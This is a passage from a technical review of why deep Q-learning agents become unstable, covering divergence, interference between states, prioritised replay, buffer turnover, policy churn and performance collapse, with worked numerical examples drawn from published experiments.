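Vincent and colleagues keep an old copy of only the last linear layer and apply it to the current network's features to compute targets. The targets still move when an update changes the shared features, but not when it changes only the current last layer. According to the project page, *iS-QL*, the size of the target changes and the gradient alignment are closer to those of an agent with a full target network than to those of an agent without one. The method can be combined with layer normalisation.

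### Why divergence is a different failure

Bootstrapping can also make the estimates grow without limit. In 1995 Leemon Baird constructed a small problem in which this happens to a linear estimator, even though every reward is zero and the estimator can represent the correct values exactly. The estimates diverge because the algorithm updates all states equally often, while an agent following the policy would visit some much more often than others. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the *deadly triad*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that TD learning with a linear estimator converges when the data come from the policy itself.

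The earlier example of divergence, in which two states share one feature with values 1 and 2, comes from a 1997 paper by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. Suppose the second state almost always leads back to itself. With γ = 0.9, an update on the first state raises the weight w by 0.8αw, while one on the second lowers it by 0.4αw. The weight shrinks only if the second state receives more than twice as many updates as the first. An agent that follows the policy spends long stretches in the second state, so its updates easily meet this condition, but updates from a replay buffer with a different mix of states may not.

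A target network slows this divergence but does not prevent it. If the agent trains only on the first state, after each refresh the weight settles at 1.8 times its previous value. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, also added a second learnable weight to the example. With it, the estimates grew at first, as if diverging, but later returned to the correct values.

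They found a similar pattern in deep networks when they trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, using 336 settings and running each three times. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They called any estimate beyond this limit *soft divergence*. Estimates often climbed above a million and then fell back below 100, but they did not grow without bound in any run.

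Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning. To find out how much of this came from overestimation, van Hasselt and colleagues had an old copy of the network choose the best next action while the current network supplied that action's value. This reduced overestimation but left the targets moving, and soft divergence fell to 33% of runs. When the current network chose the action and the old copy supplied the value, soft divergence fell to about 10%. Holding the values fixed therefore appears to help beyond reducing overestimation.

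Relying less on bootstrapping also reduced soft divergence. With plain Q-learning, 94% of runs showed soft divergence when the target used the estimate for the next state, and 21% when it used ten steps of actual rewards followed by an estimate. Runs with soft divergence generally scored poorly, but some agents played reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, presumably because the errors didn't change the ranking of the actions.

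Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, wrote a small update in a form that separates the three parts of the triad:

$$Q_{\text{new}} \;\approx\; Q + \alpha\,K D\,(\mathcal{T}Q - Q)$$

Here Q is the vector of estimates for all state-action pairs, and 𝒯Q is the vector of their bootstrapped targets. The diagonal matrix D gives each pair's share of the buffer. K contains the kernel k between every two state-action pairs, so its off-diagonal entries describe how an update on one pair changes the estimates for others.

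"Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning" analyzes a matrix K, whose off-diagonal entries measure how much updating the value of one state-action pair changes the values of others. It proves that the updates converge to the correct values for a fixed K if the step size and the off-diagonal entries are small enough. If the buffer contains every pair equally often and γ = 0.99, the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row can add up to at most 0.5% of the diagonal entry. Almost no useful network meets this condition, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, so agents that violate it may still learn.

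Achiam and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that can arise when the replay buffer lacks certain actions. Updates on other actions raise the value estimates for the missing ones, and the buffer has no data to correct them. Bootstrapping then carries the high estimates into the targets, and training on those targets raises the estimates further.

PreQN is an algorithm built to test the role of K. It calculates how the update for each transition in a batch would affect the others and adjusts the errors to cancel these effects. It also shortens any step that fails to move the estimates towards their targets. PreQN learned five simulated robot tasks without a target network, with results comparable to those of two standard methods that use one. It still diverged occasionally with rectified linear units, a common type of hidden unit. A lower learning rate prevented this but also reduced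 performance. The experiment suggests that side effects on other states are one reason moving targets cause instability. However, the cancellation covers only states in the same batch, and the step-size check may account for some of the stability.

The same entries of K can thus produce both interference and divergence. Interference damages estimates that were already accurate, and it occurs even with fixed labels, as in McCloskey and Cohen's sums. Divergence requires bootstrapping and can begin before the agent has learned anything. It is also easier to detect, because diverging estimates leave the range of possible values, whereas an estimate damaged by interference may look normal. Gallici and colleagues showed that layer normalisation with a small weight penalty makes the estimates converge on Baird's problem, but bounded estimates can still be wrong.

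In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the instability of deep Q-learning to a combination of biased bootstrapping, noise in choosing the best action and heavy reuse of data. They also identify a self-reinforcing trap that rewards can trigger.

### TD learning and weak transfer between states

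Moving targets also seem to affect how much a network generalises. Bengio and colleagues found that when a network learns by TD, training on one state tends to change its estimates for other states very little. Such a network behaves somewhat like a lookup table and memorises its training data.

Their first experiments turned image classification into a game. An agent saw an 8-by-8-pixel window at the centre of an image and could move the window to reveal more or guess what the image showed. They compared Q-learning agents with ordinary classifiers of the same architecture, varying the network's size and using between 20 and 50,000 training images. They measured the kernel k between examples and the *generalisation gap*, the difference between performance on training images and on new ones.

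In the classifiers, a small k went with a small gap, with a correlation above 0.9. In the Q-learning agents, a small k went with a large gap given enough data, but this trend was too weak to be clear when the researchers pooled training sets of all sizes. Larger networks had a smaller k under TD learning but a larger k in classification. Networks trained to predict fixed numbers sometimes resembled the Q-learning agents, so bootstrapping may not be the only cause.

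Experiments on Atari games give more direct evidence. On Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Seaquest, Bengio and colleagues updated the network on one state and measured the change in squared TD error for states up to 30 steps before and after it. When the network learned from fixed targets supplied by an expert agent, an update also reduced the error for states within about ten steps on either side. With Q-learning, the reduction for neighbouring states was more than ten times smaller and faded faster with distance. With plain gradient descent and RMSProp, two of the four optimisers tested, updates slightly increased the error for neighbouring states on average.

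They then varied λ while a network learned the values of an expert's policy on Ms. Pac-Man. With λ closer to 1, the gradients at neighbouring states were more similar, and an update on one state helped the others more. A higher λ replaces more of the network's estimates with actual rewards, so this result supports the view that bootstrapping weakens transfer.

One likely reason is that bootstrapped targets can push the estimates of successive states in opposite directions. Suppose a game has no rewards, γ is 1, and k is about 1 for every pair of states. If the estimates for six successive states are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each of the first five is 1 below its target. Raising one of these estimates raises the others too, so all five move in the right direction. If the estimates are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors have the same size but alternate in sign, so an update that helps one state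 harms its neighbours.

On Ms. Pac-Man, networks performed much worse when the sign of the error changed often between neighbouring states and k was large. Bengio and colleagues suspect that such conflicts gradually reduce k during training, but say the full mechanism remains unclear. In a related explanation, Lyle attributes memorisation in deep reinforcement learning to the lack of structure in early targets. A network that first learns to fit erratic targets may continue to treat similar states as unrelated.

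### Weak average transfer and severe interference

These findings can be consistent with severe interference in TD learning. Updates can have little average effect on other states because their benefits and harms nearly cancel. If 99 updates each reduce the loss on some old state by 0.01 and one update increases it by 1, the average change is only 0.0001, but that one update may have ruined the estimate. For a similar reason, Liu and colleagues score an agent by its worst stretches of training, not by the average over all of them. Bengio and colleagues average their Atari curves over games and runs, so the curves cannot rule out rare cases of severe interference.

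Small effects can also add up when the data are correlated. If each update moves an old estimate 0.1% of the remaining distance towards a wrong value, 1,000 such updates move it 63% of the way. With well-mixed data, updates in other directions would offset much of this drift, but an agent that spends a long time in one part of a game may produce many consecutive updates in the same direction.

When a network generalises well, training on one state can repair damaged estimates for similar states that are no longer in the data. When transfer is weak, as in a network that behaves like a lookup table, training on one state does less damage to the estimates for other states but also repairs them less, so a damaged estimate may stay wrong until the agent trains on that exact state again. The Atari measurements covered only 30 steps in either direction, too few to determine how training on a late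 part of a game affects the estimates for an early part.

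## Prioritised replay and the shifting contents of the buffer

How soon a DQN agent corrects a damaged value estimate depends on how long the replay buffer keeps the relevant transitions and how often the agent samples them.

### Drawing surprising transitions more often

Uniform sampling gives every stored transition the same chance. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, favoured transitions with large TD errors, on the grounds that the agent probably has more to learn from them. Their program draws transition i with probability

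$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

The *priority* p of a transition is the size of its last recorded TD error plus a tiny constant ε, so that transitions with zero error can still be sampled. The exponent α sets how strongly sampling favours high-priority transitions, from uniform sampling at α = 0 to sampling in proportion to p at α = 1.

Suppose a buffer holds 900 familiar transitions with a TD error of 0.1 and 100 new ones with an error of 1.0. The new ones make up 10% of a uniform batch. With α = 0.6, the value Schaul and colleagues used on Atari, each familiar transition has a weight of 0.1^0.6, or about 0.25, and each new one has a weight of 1. The new ones then make up 100/(226 + 100), or about 31% of a batch. With α = 1 they make up about 53%.

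This preference changes what the network learns, so the program partly corrects for it by multiplying each TD error in the update by a weight:

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

With a priority exponent α of 0.6 and full importance-sampling correction (β = 1), a new transition has a weight of 0.33 and a familiar one 1.30. New transitions are sampled three times as often but count a third as much, so they make up 10% of the average update, as they would with uniform sampling. Schaul and colleagues raise β from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training. At 0.4, new transitions make up about 20% of the average update.

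Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026) point out in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* that even full correction leaves the sampling itself skewed. The new transitions still fill 31% of each batch, and the familiar ones are drawn less often than before. Standard implementations also divide all the weights in a batch by the largest, which changes the average update again. In a batch of one, for example, the weight is always 1, whatever the value of β. The weights can only restore the mix of transitions in the buffer, which may differ greatly from the mix of states the agent needs to handle.

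One test problem shows how much partial importance-sampling correction can matter. A safe action always gives a reward of 2, while a risky one gives 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 1. The rare reward produces a very large TD error, so it is replayed too often. With α = 0.6 and unnormalised weights, the estimate for the risky action settles at about 5.4 without correction, 3.3 with β = 0.4 and the correct value of 1 with β = 1. The agent prefers the risky action until β reaches about 0.7. In the experiment, agents with prioritised replay eventually learned to take the safe action, but later than agents with uniform replay. The sampling rule does not distinguish between large TD errors caused by novelty, forgetting or chance.

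### How the sampling can swing back and forth

Training reduces the errors on the new transitions in the buffer of 1,000. If those updates also damage the estimates for familiar states, the errors on those states rise. The table shows the new transitions' share of a batch at three moments, assuming that every priority is up to date.

| Error on new | Error on familiar | Uniform | α = 0.6 | α = 1 |
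|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 10% | 31% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 10% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

By the last row, the program has almost stopped training on the new transitions. If relearning the familiar ones then damages the new estimates, the errors return to their values in the first row and the cycle repeats.

Up-to-date priorities make large swings less likely, because the sampling shifts towards the familiar transitions as soon as their errors start to rise. In the earlier two-state example, a program that always picked the state with the larger current error would alternate between A and B. But recomputing a million TD errors after every update would take too long, so the program refreshes a transition's priority only when it replays that transition. After the first update on B, the true error at A is 0.5, but the recorded error is still zero. A program that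 always picks the largest recorded error will ignore A as long as anything else in the buffer has a larger one, and something usually does, because new transitions enter with the highest priority so far.

Random sampling reduces this problem but does not remove it. With α = 0.6 and batches of 32, the program draws each familiar transition about once every 41 updates, compared with 31 under uniform sampling. It would draw a transition with a recorded error of 0.001 only about once every 640 updates. DQN trains on one batch for every four new transitions, so it replaces a buffer of 1,000 in 250 updates. This transition would therefore probably leave the buffer before the program drew it again. As a result, the program can take longest to detect forgetting in the states the network had learned best. If a recorded error is too high, the program soon draws the transition and corrects the record.

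Experiments have given mixed results on how much outdated priorities matter. Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, trained DQN on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used a small network, with two layers of 16 units, so that each update would disturb its value estimates for many other states. The agent performed significantly better when they refreshed every priority than when they used standard prioritised replay.

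Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, found no such benefit when neural networks learned the values of a fixed policy on a chain of 50 states. They also tested an agent that refreshed its priorities frequently and never drew the same transition twice in a batch. With networks of 64 units per layer, this agent did no better than one with uniform replay on four small control tasks, including Mountain Car. Outdated priorities can therefore hurt, but refreshing them does not reliably make prioritised replay better than uniform replay.

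Schaul and colleagues had already suggested remedying this with a bonus that grows with the time since a transition's last replay. They also proposed using priorities to decide which transitions to delete, and warned that this might require keeping enough old experience "to prevent cycles".

### Which stages of Montezuma's Revenge an agent trains on

Fedus and colleagues recorded such changes in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms, collects keys and rarely scores. Their agent was Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines several improvements, including prioritised replay. They divided the game into contexts, each containing all the states at one score, and tracked how often the agent sampled states from each of the first five contexts in its buffer.

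At first the agent trained almost entirely on the opening context because it had reached no other. It then moved through the later contexts in turn. For a while it trained on all of them together, but later almost exclusively on the last. After it had discovered all five, the sampling oscillated between them. This pattern resembles the sequential training that produced catastrophic interference in the early experiments, rather than the shuffled training that prevented it.

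The concentration on late contexts is surprising because every game starts in the first one, so the agent keeps producing data from it. Those data can still make up little of each batch if the agent spends most of its time in later contexts and its errors are larger there. Suppose the agent needs 200 steps to reach the furthest point it knows and then wanders there for 1,800. The early states make up 10% of the buffer. If the errors at the far end are also ten times as large, prioritised sampling with α = 0.6 reduces the early states' share of each batch to 2.7%.

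The record has no matching curves for uniform replay, so it cannot separate these two effects. It also shows what the agent trained on without measuring what it forgot. Fedus and colleagues say prioritised replay can make interference worse, but they expect marked shifts in the training data under uniform replay too, because an agent exploring at the frontier fills the buffer with data from there.

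### When old data leave the buffer

According to *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), agents based on DQN often keep its original buffer capacity of a million transitions. If such an agent stops visiting part of a game, new data overwrite all the transitions from that part within a million steps, even if the network still needs them. Even before then, the uneven distribution of experiences in a large buffer can leave the agent open to interference, as Zhang and colleagues note.

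An experiment with a simulated car shows the effect of this turnover, though it used deliberate task switches. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned four kinds of parking in sequence, starting with perpendicular parking and spending 500,000 steps on each. PPO, which discards its data after each round, lost the perpendicular parking skill soon after the first switch. SAC, with a buffer of a million transitions, kept it until about step 1.25 million.

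The timing of the forgetting fits the contents of the buffer. At step 1 million the buffer had just filled, and half of its data still came from perpendicular parking. By step 1.25 million, new data had overwritten half of those transitions, so they made up only a quarter of the buffer, and by step 1.5 million none would remain. However, the third parking task also began at step 1 million, so its updates may have been more damaging than those of the second. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, SAC again kept its old skills while the buffer held enough old data.

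*Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (2018) compared buffer sizes using a network that learned five tasks in sequence. With an unlimited buffer, the network resisted forgetting and outperformed networks trained for equally long on a single task. With a limited buffer that deleted the oldest data first, the network's performance on the earlier single-lane driving tasks fell when it moved on to a harder task.

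In a single game, the old states remain available and the agent may keep passing through them, so favouring recent data can be an advantage. Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested a sampling rule that makes the newest transition in a full buffer about a thousand times as likely to be drawn as the oldest, with only 3% of draws coming from the older half of the buffer. On 56 Atari games, this rule improved DQN's average score during training by 18.9% compared with uniform replay.

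This is evidence that a faster shift in the training data does not necessarily make an agent worse. Either forgetting was not what held DQN back in most of these games, or a small amount of old data was enough to limit forgetting. The second explanation would fit the language-model experiment by Qin and colleagues, in which reviews took up only about 2% of training.

Cutting off old data more sharply worked less well. On simulated humanoid tasks, Korniak and colleagues compared three sampling rules whose samples had the same average age. Compared with uniform sampling from a million transitions, the smooth preference for new data improved learning by 12.9%, and uniform sampling from a buffer of only 300,000 improved it by 4.6%. A rule that concentrated more heavily on a few recent transitions reduced it by 41.4%. The researchers attribute these differences to the variety of the data in each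 update, but they did not measure forgetting, which could also have contributed.

### Whether prioritised replay helps or harms

In the original experiments by Schaul and colleagues, prioritised replay raised DQN's score on 41 of 49 Atari games and increased the median from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human level is 100%. With Double DQN, a stronger baseline that reduces overestimation, it raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128% and made learning about twice as fast. These final scores come from a single training run per game. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that prioritised replay was also among the most important components of the original Rainbow agent, whose performance fell substantially without it.

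More recent comparisons have given mixed results. Prioritised replay does well when useful transitions are rare. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), prioritised replay raised the success rate from 20% to 76% on DoorKey, a gridworld with a locked door, and from 44% to 62% on another task, Scene-5. Korniak and colleagues found little difference between prioritised and uniform replay on 29 humanoid tasks, and a modest gain from prioritised replay when one agent learned 20 tasks together.

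On MinAtar, *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that prioritised replay alone scored 9.4% below uniform replay. Combined with a method that favours transitions whose targets are better aligned with the current network, it scored 82.7% above uniform replay. How well prioritised replay works may therefore depend on the quality of the targets. If a target is wrong and the TD error is large, prioritised replay trains the network more often towards the wrong value.

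Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof made the rewards in MinAtar games noisier without changing their average, by turning 2% of the positive rewards into large penalties and slightly raising the rest. Averaged over training, prioritised replay scored 1.8 in Freeway against 49.1 for uniform replay, and 19.6 in Space Invaders against 73.9. It also did much worse in Asterix and Seaquest, but not in Breakout.

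They then used the priorities only to choose a group of transitions with similar states and the same action, and drew a transition uniformly from that group. This raised the scores to 38.6 in Freeway and 75.6 in Space Invaders. Most of the harm therefore came from replaying rare outcomes too often, rather than particular states.

The chain of 50 states gives more direct evidence that prioritisation can worsen side effects on other states. Panahi and colleagues tested a simple version with α = 1 and no correction. Prioritisation sped up learning when the agent stored its values in a table, but with a neural network the average error rose before it fell. They suggest that drawing the single rewarding transition so often made the network overestimate nearby states, and that bootstrapping then spread the overestimates along the chain. Refreshing a target network less often reduced the rise in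 error, which supports this explanation. The policy was fixed, so changes in behaviour played no part. But the rise came early in learning, when the network had little accuracy to lose, and the full method of Schaul and colleagues avoided it.

Prioritisation could also repair interference, because a familiar state becomes more likely to be replayed once the program has recorded its higher error. None of these comparisons tests this directly, but one result from Panahi and colleagues is suggestive. They trained 100 DQN agents of each type on Cliffworld, a small gridworld with a large penalty for stepping off a cliff. Agents with uniform replay occasionally performed very badly, even late in training. Agents with standard prioritised replay did so less often, and the most stable agents were those whose priorities used a learned estimate of the expected TD error, which averages out random variation.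 Agents with prioritised replay of any type learned no faster on average than those with uniform replay, and the averaged curve for uniform replay showed only a small dip where individual agents had lost most of their performance.

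## From interference to sudden performance collapse

A DQN update usually changes each value estimate only slightly, yet an agent's return can fall sharply within a short stretch of training. The fall is abrupt because the agent chooses actions by how their estimated values rank. One action's estimate can decline over many updates without changing the ranking, then drop below another's in a single update.

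### When one estimate overtakes another

Suppose that state A in the two-state estimator also offers a second action, worth 0.8, whose estimate is correct and unaffected by updates on B. With a step size of 0.05, successive updates on B lower the estimate for the first action at A from 1 to 0.95, 0.905, 0.865, 0.828 and 0.795. The agent still picks the first action after four updates, but after the fifth it picks the second on every visit to A. Further updates lower the first estimate towards 0.5 without changing the agent's behaviour.

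The switch lowers the return by only 0.2 here, the difference between the values of the two actions. In the corridor, a similar error lowers it much more. Suppose the agent has learned every value correctly. On square 4, stepping right has a value of 2.43 and stepping left has a value of 1.97, since an agent that steps left can turn round and still reach the large reward. If interference lowers the estimate for stepping right by 0.5, the agent steps left to square 3. Its estimates there are still correct, so it steps right, back to square 4, where it steps left again. Unless a random step breaks the cycle, the agent never reaches a reward, and its return falls from 2.43 to 0.

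The value of 1.97 assumes one wrong step followed by good play, but a greedy agent repeats the wrong step on every visit. Sham Kakade and John Langford proved a formula for the total cost in 2002. Write ΔV for the change in the expected return from the start of the game when an agent replaces an old policy π with a new policy π′. Then

$$\Delta V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s} d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_{a}\pi'(a \mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

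The *advantage* A^π(s, a) is how much more return the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and then following π than from following π throughout. In the corridor, stepping left on square 4 has an advantage of −0.46, and the agent incurs this loss on every second step. The discounted losses add up to the full 2.43.

The average in this formula runs over the states that the new policy visits. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, extend it to an agent that has only estimates to go on. They prove that

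$$\Delta V \;\ge\; \frac{\hat{A} - \varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where Â is the average advantage that the estimates predict for the new policy and ε is the average error of those estimates, again over the states and actions of the new policy. An agent's estimates can therefore be perfectly accurate on its current training data and still lead it to a worse policy.

### The feedback loop

In an agent that learns from its own experience, a flipped action also changes the data:

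1. Updates on the states in the current batches change the estimates for other states.
2. In one of those states, a damaged estimate crosses a rival and the greedy action flips.
3. The agent now visits different states, and transitions from them gradually replace the old ones in the buffer.
4. Training on the new transitions changes further estimates, while the damaged one gets less and less training.

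Whether the loop continues depends largely on the direction of the error. While the corridor agent shuttles between squares 3 and 4, the target for stepping right on square 3 falls to 0.9 × 1.97 = 1.77. The target for stepping left on square 4 then falls to 1.59, which is below the damaged estimate of 1.93 for stepping right. After enough updates on the data its mistake produced, the agent steps right again, collects its reward and repairs the damage.

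In state A, acting greedily does not correct the error. The second action really is worth 0.8, so taking it confirms its estimate, and the estimate for the better action stays too low until the agent tries that action again or draws an old transition from the buffer. If the agent acts at random 1% of the time and has two actions, it tries the better one on about one visit in 200. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes the general pattern, in which acting greedily corrects overestimates but correcting underestimates takes exploration. Lasting damage is therefore most likely where interference pushes the estimate for a good action just below the estimate for a tolerable one.

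Sandhu and Parr traced a collapse of this kind in Four Rooms, a gridworld small enough to compare the agent's estimates with the true values. The agent starts in the top-left room and has to reach a goal in the bottom-right room, but its moves sometimes take it in an unintended direction. The best route usually leads through the top-right room, but an agent that has strayed towards the bottom-left room should continue through that room instead.

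In one experiment, a PPO agent trained for 195 iterations. Around iteration 50, its critic overestimated the value of the squares along the left wall. By iteration 60, the policy had learned to avoid the bottom-left room, so the agent collected too little data there to correct the critic. The return fell suddenly at about iteration 80, and by iteration 90 the policy's true value in the neglected squares had dropped greatly. The return later recovered, but only because the agent had become better at staying out of that room. At the end of training, it still played badly when a stray move took it there.

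One variant kept the policy it was evaluating fixed until the critic's estimates had settled, and it found the best policy. The trace fits the loop closely, and the exact values make the forgetting visible. However, the trace comes from one small maze, and Sandhu and Parr inferred the critic's faulty generalisation from its errors rather than measuring the effect of individual updates.

### The chain effect

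In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Hongyao Tang and Glen Berseth describe a second loop, which runs inside the networks and does not need any change in the data. It has three steps:

1. An update to the weights causes value churn and policy churn on inputs outside the batch.
2. The churn alters two quantities that later updates use: the direction in which the value network pushes the policy, and the estimated value of the action that the policy picks.
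3. The next update relies on these altered quantities, so it differs from the update the agent would have made without churn, and it causes churn of its own.

DQN has no separate policy network, so value churn changes its greedy action directly. If the greedy action changes in a next state, the bootstrapped target may change too. Tang and Berseth found that in the MinAtar version of Breakout, value churn and the share of states with a changed greedy action both grew as updates accumulated.

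In PPO, churn weakens the clipping rule because the rule acts only on the states in the current batch. Suppose the rule allows an action's probability to rise by 20% in one round, and training on a state raises it by 15%. If a later batch without that state raises it by another 10%, the probability becomes 1.15 × 1.10 = 1.265 times its original value. This 26.5% increase exceeds the 20% limit.

Tang and Berseth's derivation shows that churn biases the next update. Whether successive biases add up or cancel depends on the agent and the task, so a runaway process is possible, but the derivation does not predict when one will occur. Their method for reducing churn improved returns in most of their tests.

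### How often the greedy action changes

Greedy actions change far more often than most researchers expected. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared the greedy policy before and after single updates on 15 Atari games, using states from the replay buffer. One update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states in Double DQN and about 6% in R2D2, an agent with a recurrent network, prioritised replay and 192 copies of the game running in parallel.

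More than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, estimated how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. Their median answer was 1,000, but the correct answer is about one. Over a training run of ten million updates, the greedy action of an agent like DQN changes about a million times in each state.

Flips this frequent cannot alone explain collapse, because DQN could not learn at all if each one did serious harm. On Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with every update after the score had levelled off at a nearly perfect level. Many flips are harmless because the actions involved are about equally good, as when a player presses a direction while falling. A high rate of policy churn is therefore not a sign of damage. The damage depends on whether actions flip in states where the choice has consequences, and on how long they stay flipped.

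Schaul and colleagues then looked for the cause. Giving the agent redundant actions hardly changed the rate of churn. A learning rule that widens the gap between the best action and the others reduced it substantially, as expected if small errors can reverse a close ranking. The most important tests for the account of interference given so far concern shifting data. The researchers trained Double DQN normally for 50 million frames, then continued training on data from a frozen copy of its policy, which kept the distribution of states fixed. Churn stayed high, even when they also replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns. It fell sharply only when they froze every layer except the last, which left a linear estimator.

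"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" concludes that churn comes mainly from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. Changing policies and moving targets may add to the noise, but they are not its main source. This is strong evidence against the idea that shifting data cause most of the changes in an agent's greedy actions. It does not settle whether shifting data make some of those changes last. When batches are well mixed, an action that flips in one update can flip back in a later one.

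Churn can help an agent explore. A greedy agent whose policy changes every few frames tries many different actions, and in many games Double DQN learned well without random actions. Schaul and colleagues removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour by letting it act with its target network, which they refreshed only every 120,000 frames. Performance sometimes fell even though the agent still took 1% of its actions at random, and it collapsed in most games when they removed the random actions too. However, DQN produces much more churn than exploration needs. Refreshing the acting network about every 1,000 updates gave most of the benefit.

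### Interference and falling returns

Experiments that record interference and performance together provide more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN agent on CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a reward for every step, up to 200. They shrank the buffer to 100 transitions to provoke interference, which they measured after every update as the change in the average squared TD error on a sample of recent transitions. In a run of 300,000 steps, the returns began to swing at about 118,000, 143,000, 175,000 and 230,000 steps, each time as the interference measure began to rise.

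Interference may have caused the swings, but the measure may also have risen because performance had already begun to fail. When an agent starts to drop the pole, it reaches unfamiliar positions where its errors are large, and updates then produce larger changes in squared error. The trace also comes from an extreme setting, since a buffer of 100 transitions cannot hold even one full game.

A second test by Zhang and colleagues avoids the question of which came first. They sorted the states that a CartPole agent had visited into three groups of similar states, trained the network on one group and measured its loss on all three. Training generally reduced the loss on that group and raised it on the other two. So even a task this simple contains groups of states that interfere with each other, though Zhang and colleagues did not measure the effect on the agent's return.

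Liu and colleagues compared many agents trained with a version of DQN that keeps its behaviour fixed during each stretch of updates. They varied the length of these stretches (100, 200 or 400 updates), the size of the buffer (1,000 to 10,000 transitions) and the width of the network (64 to 512 units in each of two hidden layers). Ten runs of each combination gave 360 agents with target networks and 360 without. The tasks were CartPole and Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing up a jointed arm.

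They compared each agent's interference across iterations with a measure of *degradation*. After each iteration, they subtracted the agent's current performance from its previous best, and then averaged the largest tenth of these drops. The two measures were strongly correlated among agents with target networks. These agents also had less interference and less degradation than agents without target networks. Many of the agents without target networks suffered the largest possible degradation, and their interference scores mean little because an agent that has learned nothing has no learning for interference to undo.

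Wider networks tended to have more interference and more degradation. Tang and Berseth also found that making PPO networks larger without other changes led to more policy churn and much worse returns. Ostrovski and colleagues, however, found that wider networks did better on CartPole when learning from another agent's data. Width affects how far an update spreads, how fast the network learns and how well it can separate similar inputs, and the balance of these effects may differ between these settings.

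The correlation does not show that interference causes degradation. Wide networks, for example, could show more of both if they are less stable for some other reason, such as learning rates that are too high for them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carefully control for exploration or for the data in the buffer, and that other factors contribute to the degradation. They found a similar correlation when they fine-tuned agents that had first learned from recorded data, which makes failure to learn in the first place a less likely explanation. Showing that interference causes the degradation requires an experiment that changes only the interference.

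### Collapse on data that do not shift

The most serious objection to the account comes from experiments in which an agent's performance collapses although its data stay the same. Ostrovski and colleagues trained two Double DQN agents on identical batches in the same order, but only the *active* agent played the game. The *passive* agent generally learned much less, even though the same data had been good enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 Atari games.

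They then made the passive agent's task easier by training one agent, freezing its policy, and letting a copy with the same weights continue training on the data that the frozen policy produced. The copy only had to maintain its initial performance, but this fell rapidly in all but the easiest of the four games they examined most closely. When they froze the contents of the buffer instead, performance fell in much the same way, but more slowly.

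The collapse did not require bootstrapping either. Performance fell just as badly when the copy learned the values of the frozen policy, and even when it learned by ordinary regression on the actual returns. In these tests the copy estimated the values of the usual actions well, but it made large errors on actions that the frozen policy rarely took. It sometimes overestimated such an action and then chose it when the researchers let the copy play.

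An agent that acts randomly 1% of the time and has 18 actions takes any particular non-greedy action about once in 1,800 steps. The data therefore contain almost nothing about those actions, while every update on the greedy action can change their estimates through the shared weights. As when the training data shift, the errors affect estimates outside the batch and persist because nothing corrects them. Here, the corrections are missing because the data never covered those actions well, so the errors can persist even if the agent keeps visiting the same states and the data stay constant.

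In the same experiment, when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap to the active agent shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. A changing policy thus shifts the data but also supplies examples that correct the agent's latest mistakes. An agent trained on a completely stable stream of data would avoid the shift but lose these corrections. This evidence suggests that the corrections should often stop the feedback loop, so any account of a lasting collapse must explain why they fail.

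### Other causes of collapse

A falling return curve looks much the same whatever the cause. The table gives a sign for each of five causes and a test that can help tell them apart.

| Cause | Sign during training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Errors rise on old states after updates on other states | Brief retraining on the old transitions restores the skill |
| Loss of plasticity | Many hidden units stop responding, and the outputs hardly vary between states | The network fits new targets more slowly than an earlier copy does |
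| Divergence | Value estimates exceed the largest possible return | Compare the estimates with that limit |
| Lost exploration | The agent repeats a few behaviours and rewards stop improving | More varied actions restart learning |
| Optimiser effects | The weights make unusually large jumps when the gradients change | Rerun from before the fall with the optimiser's stored averages reset |

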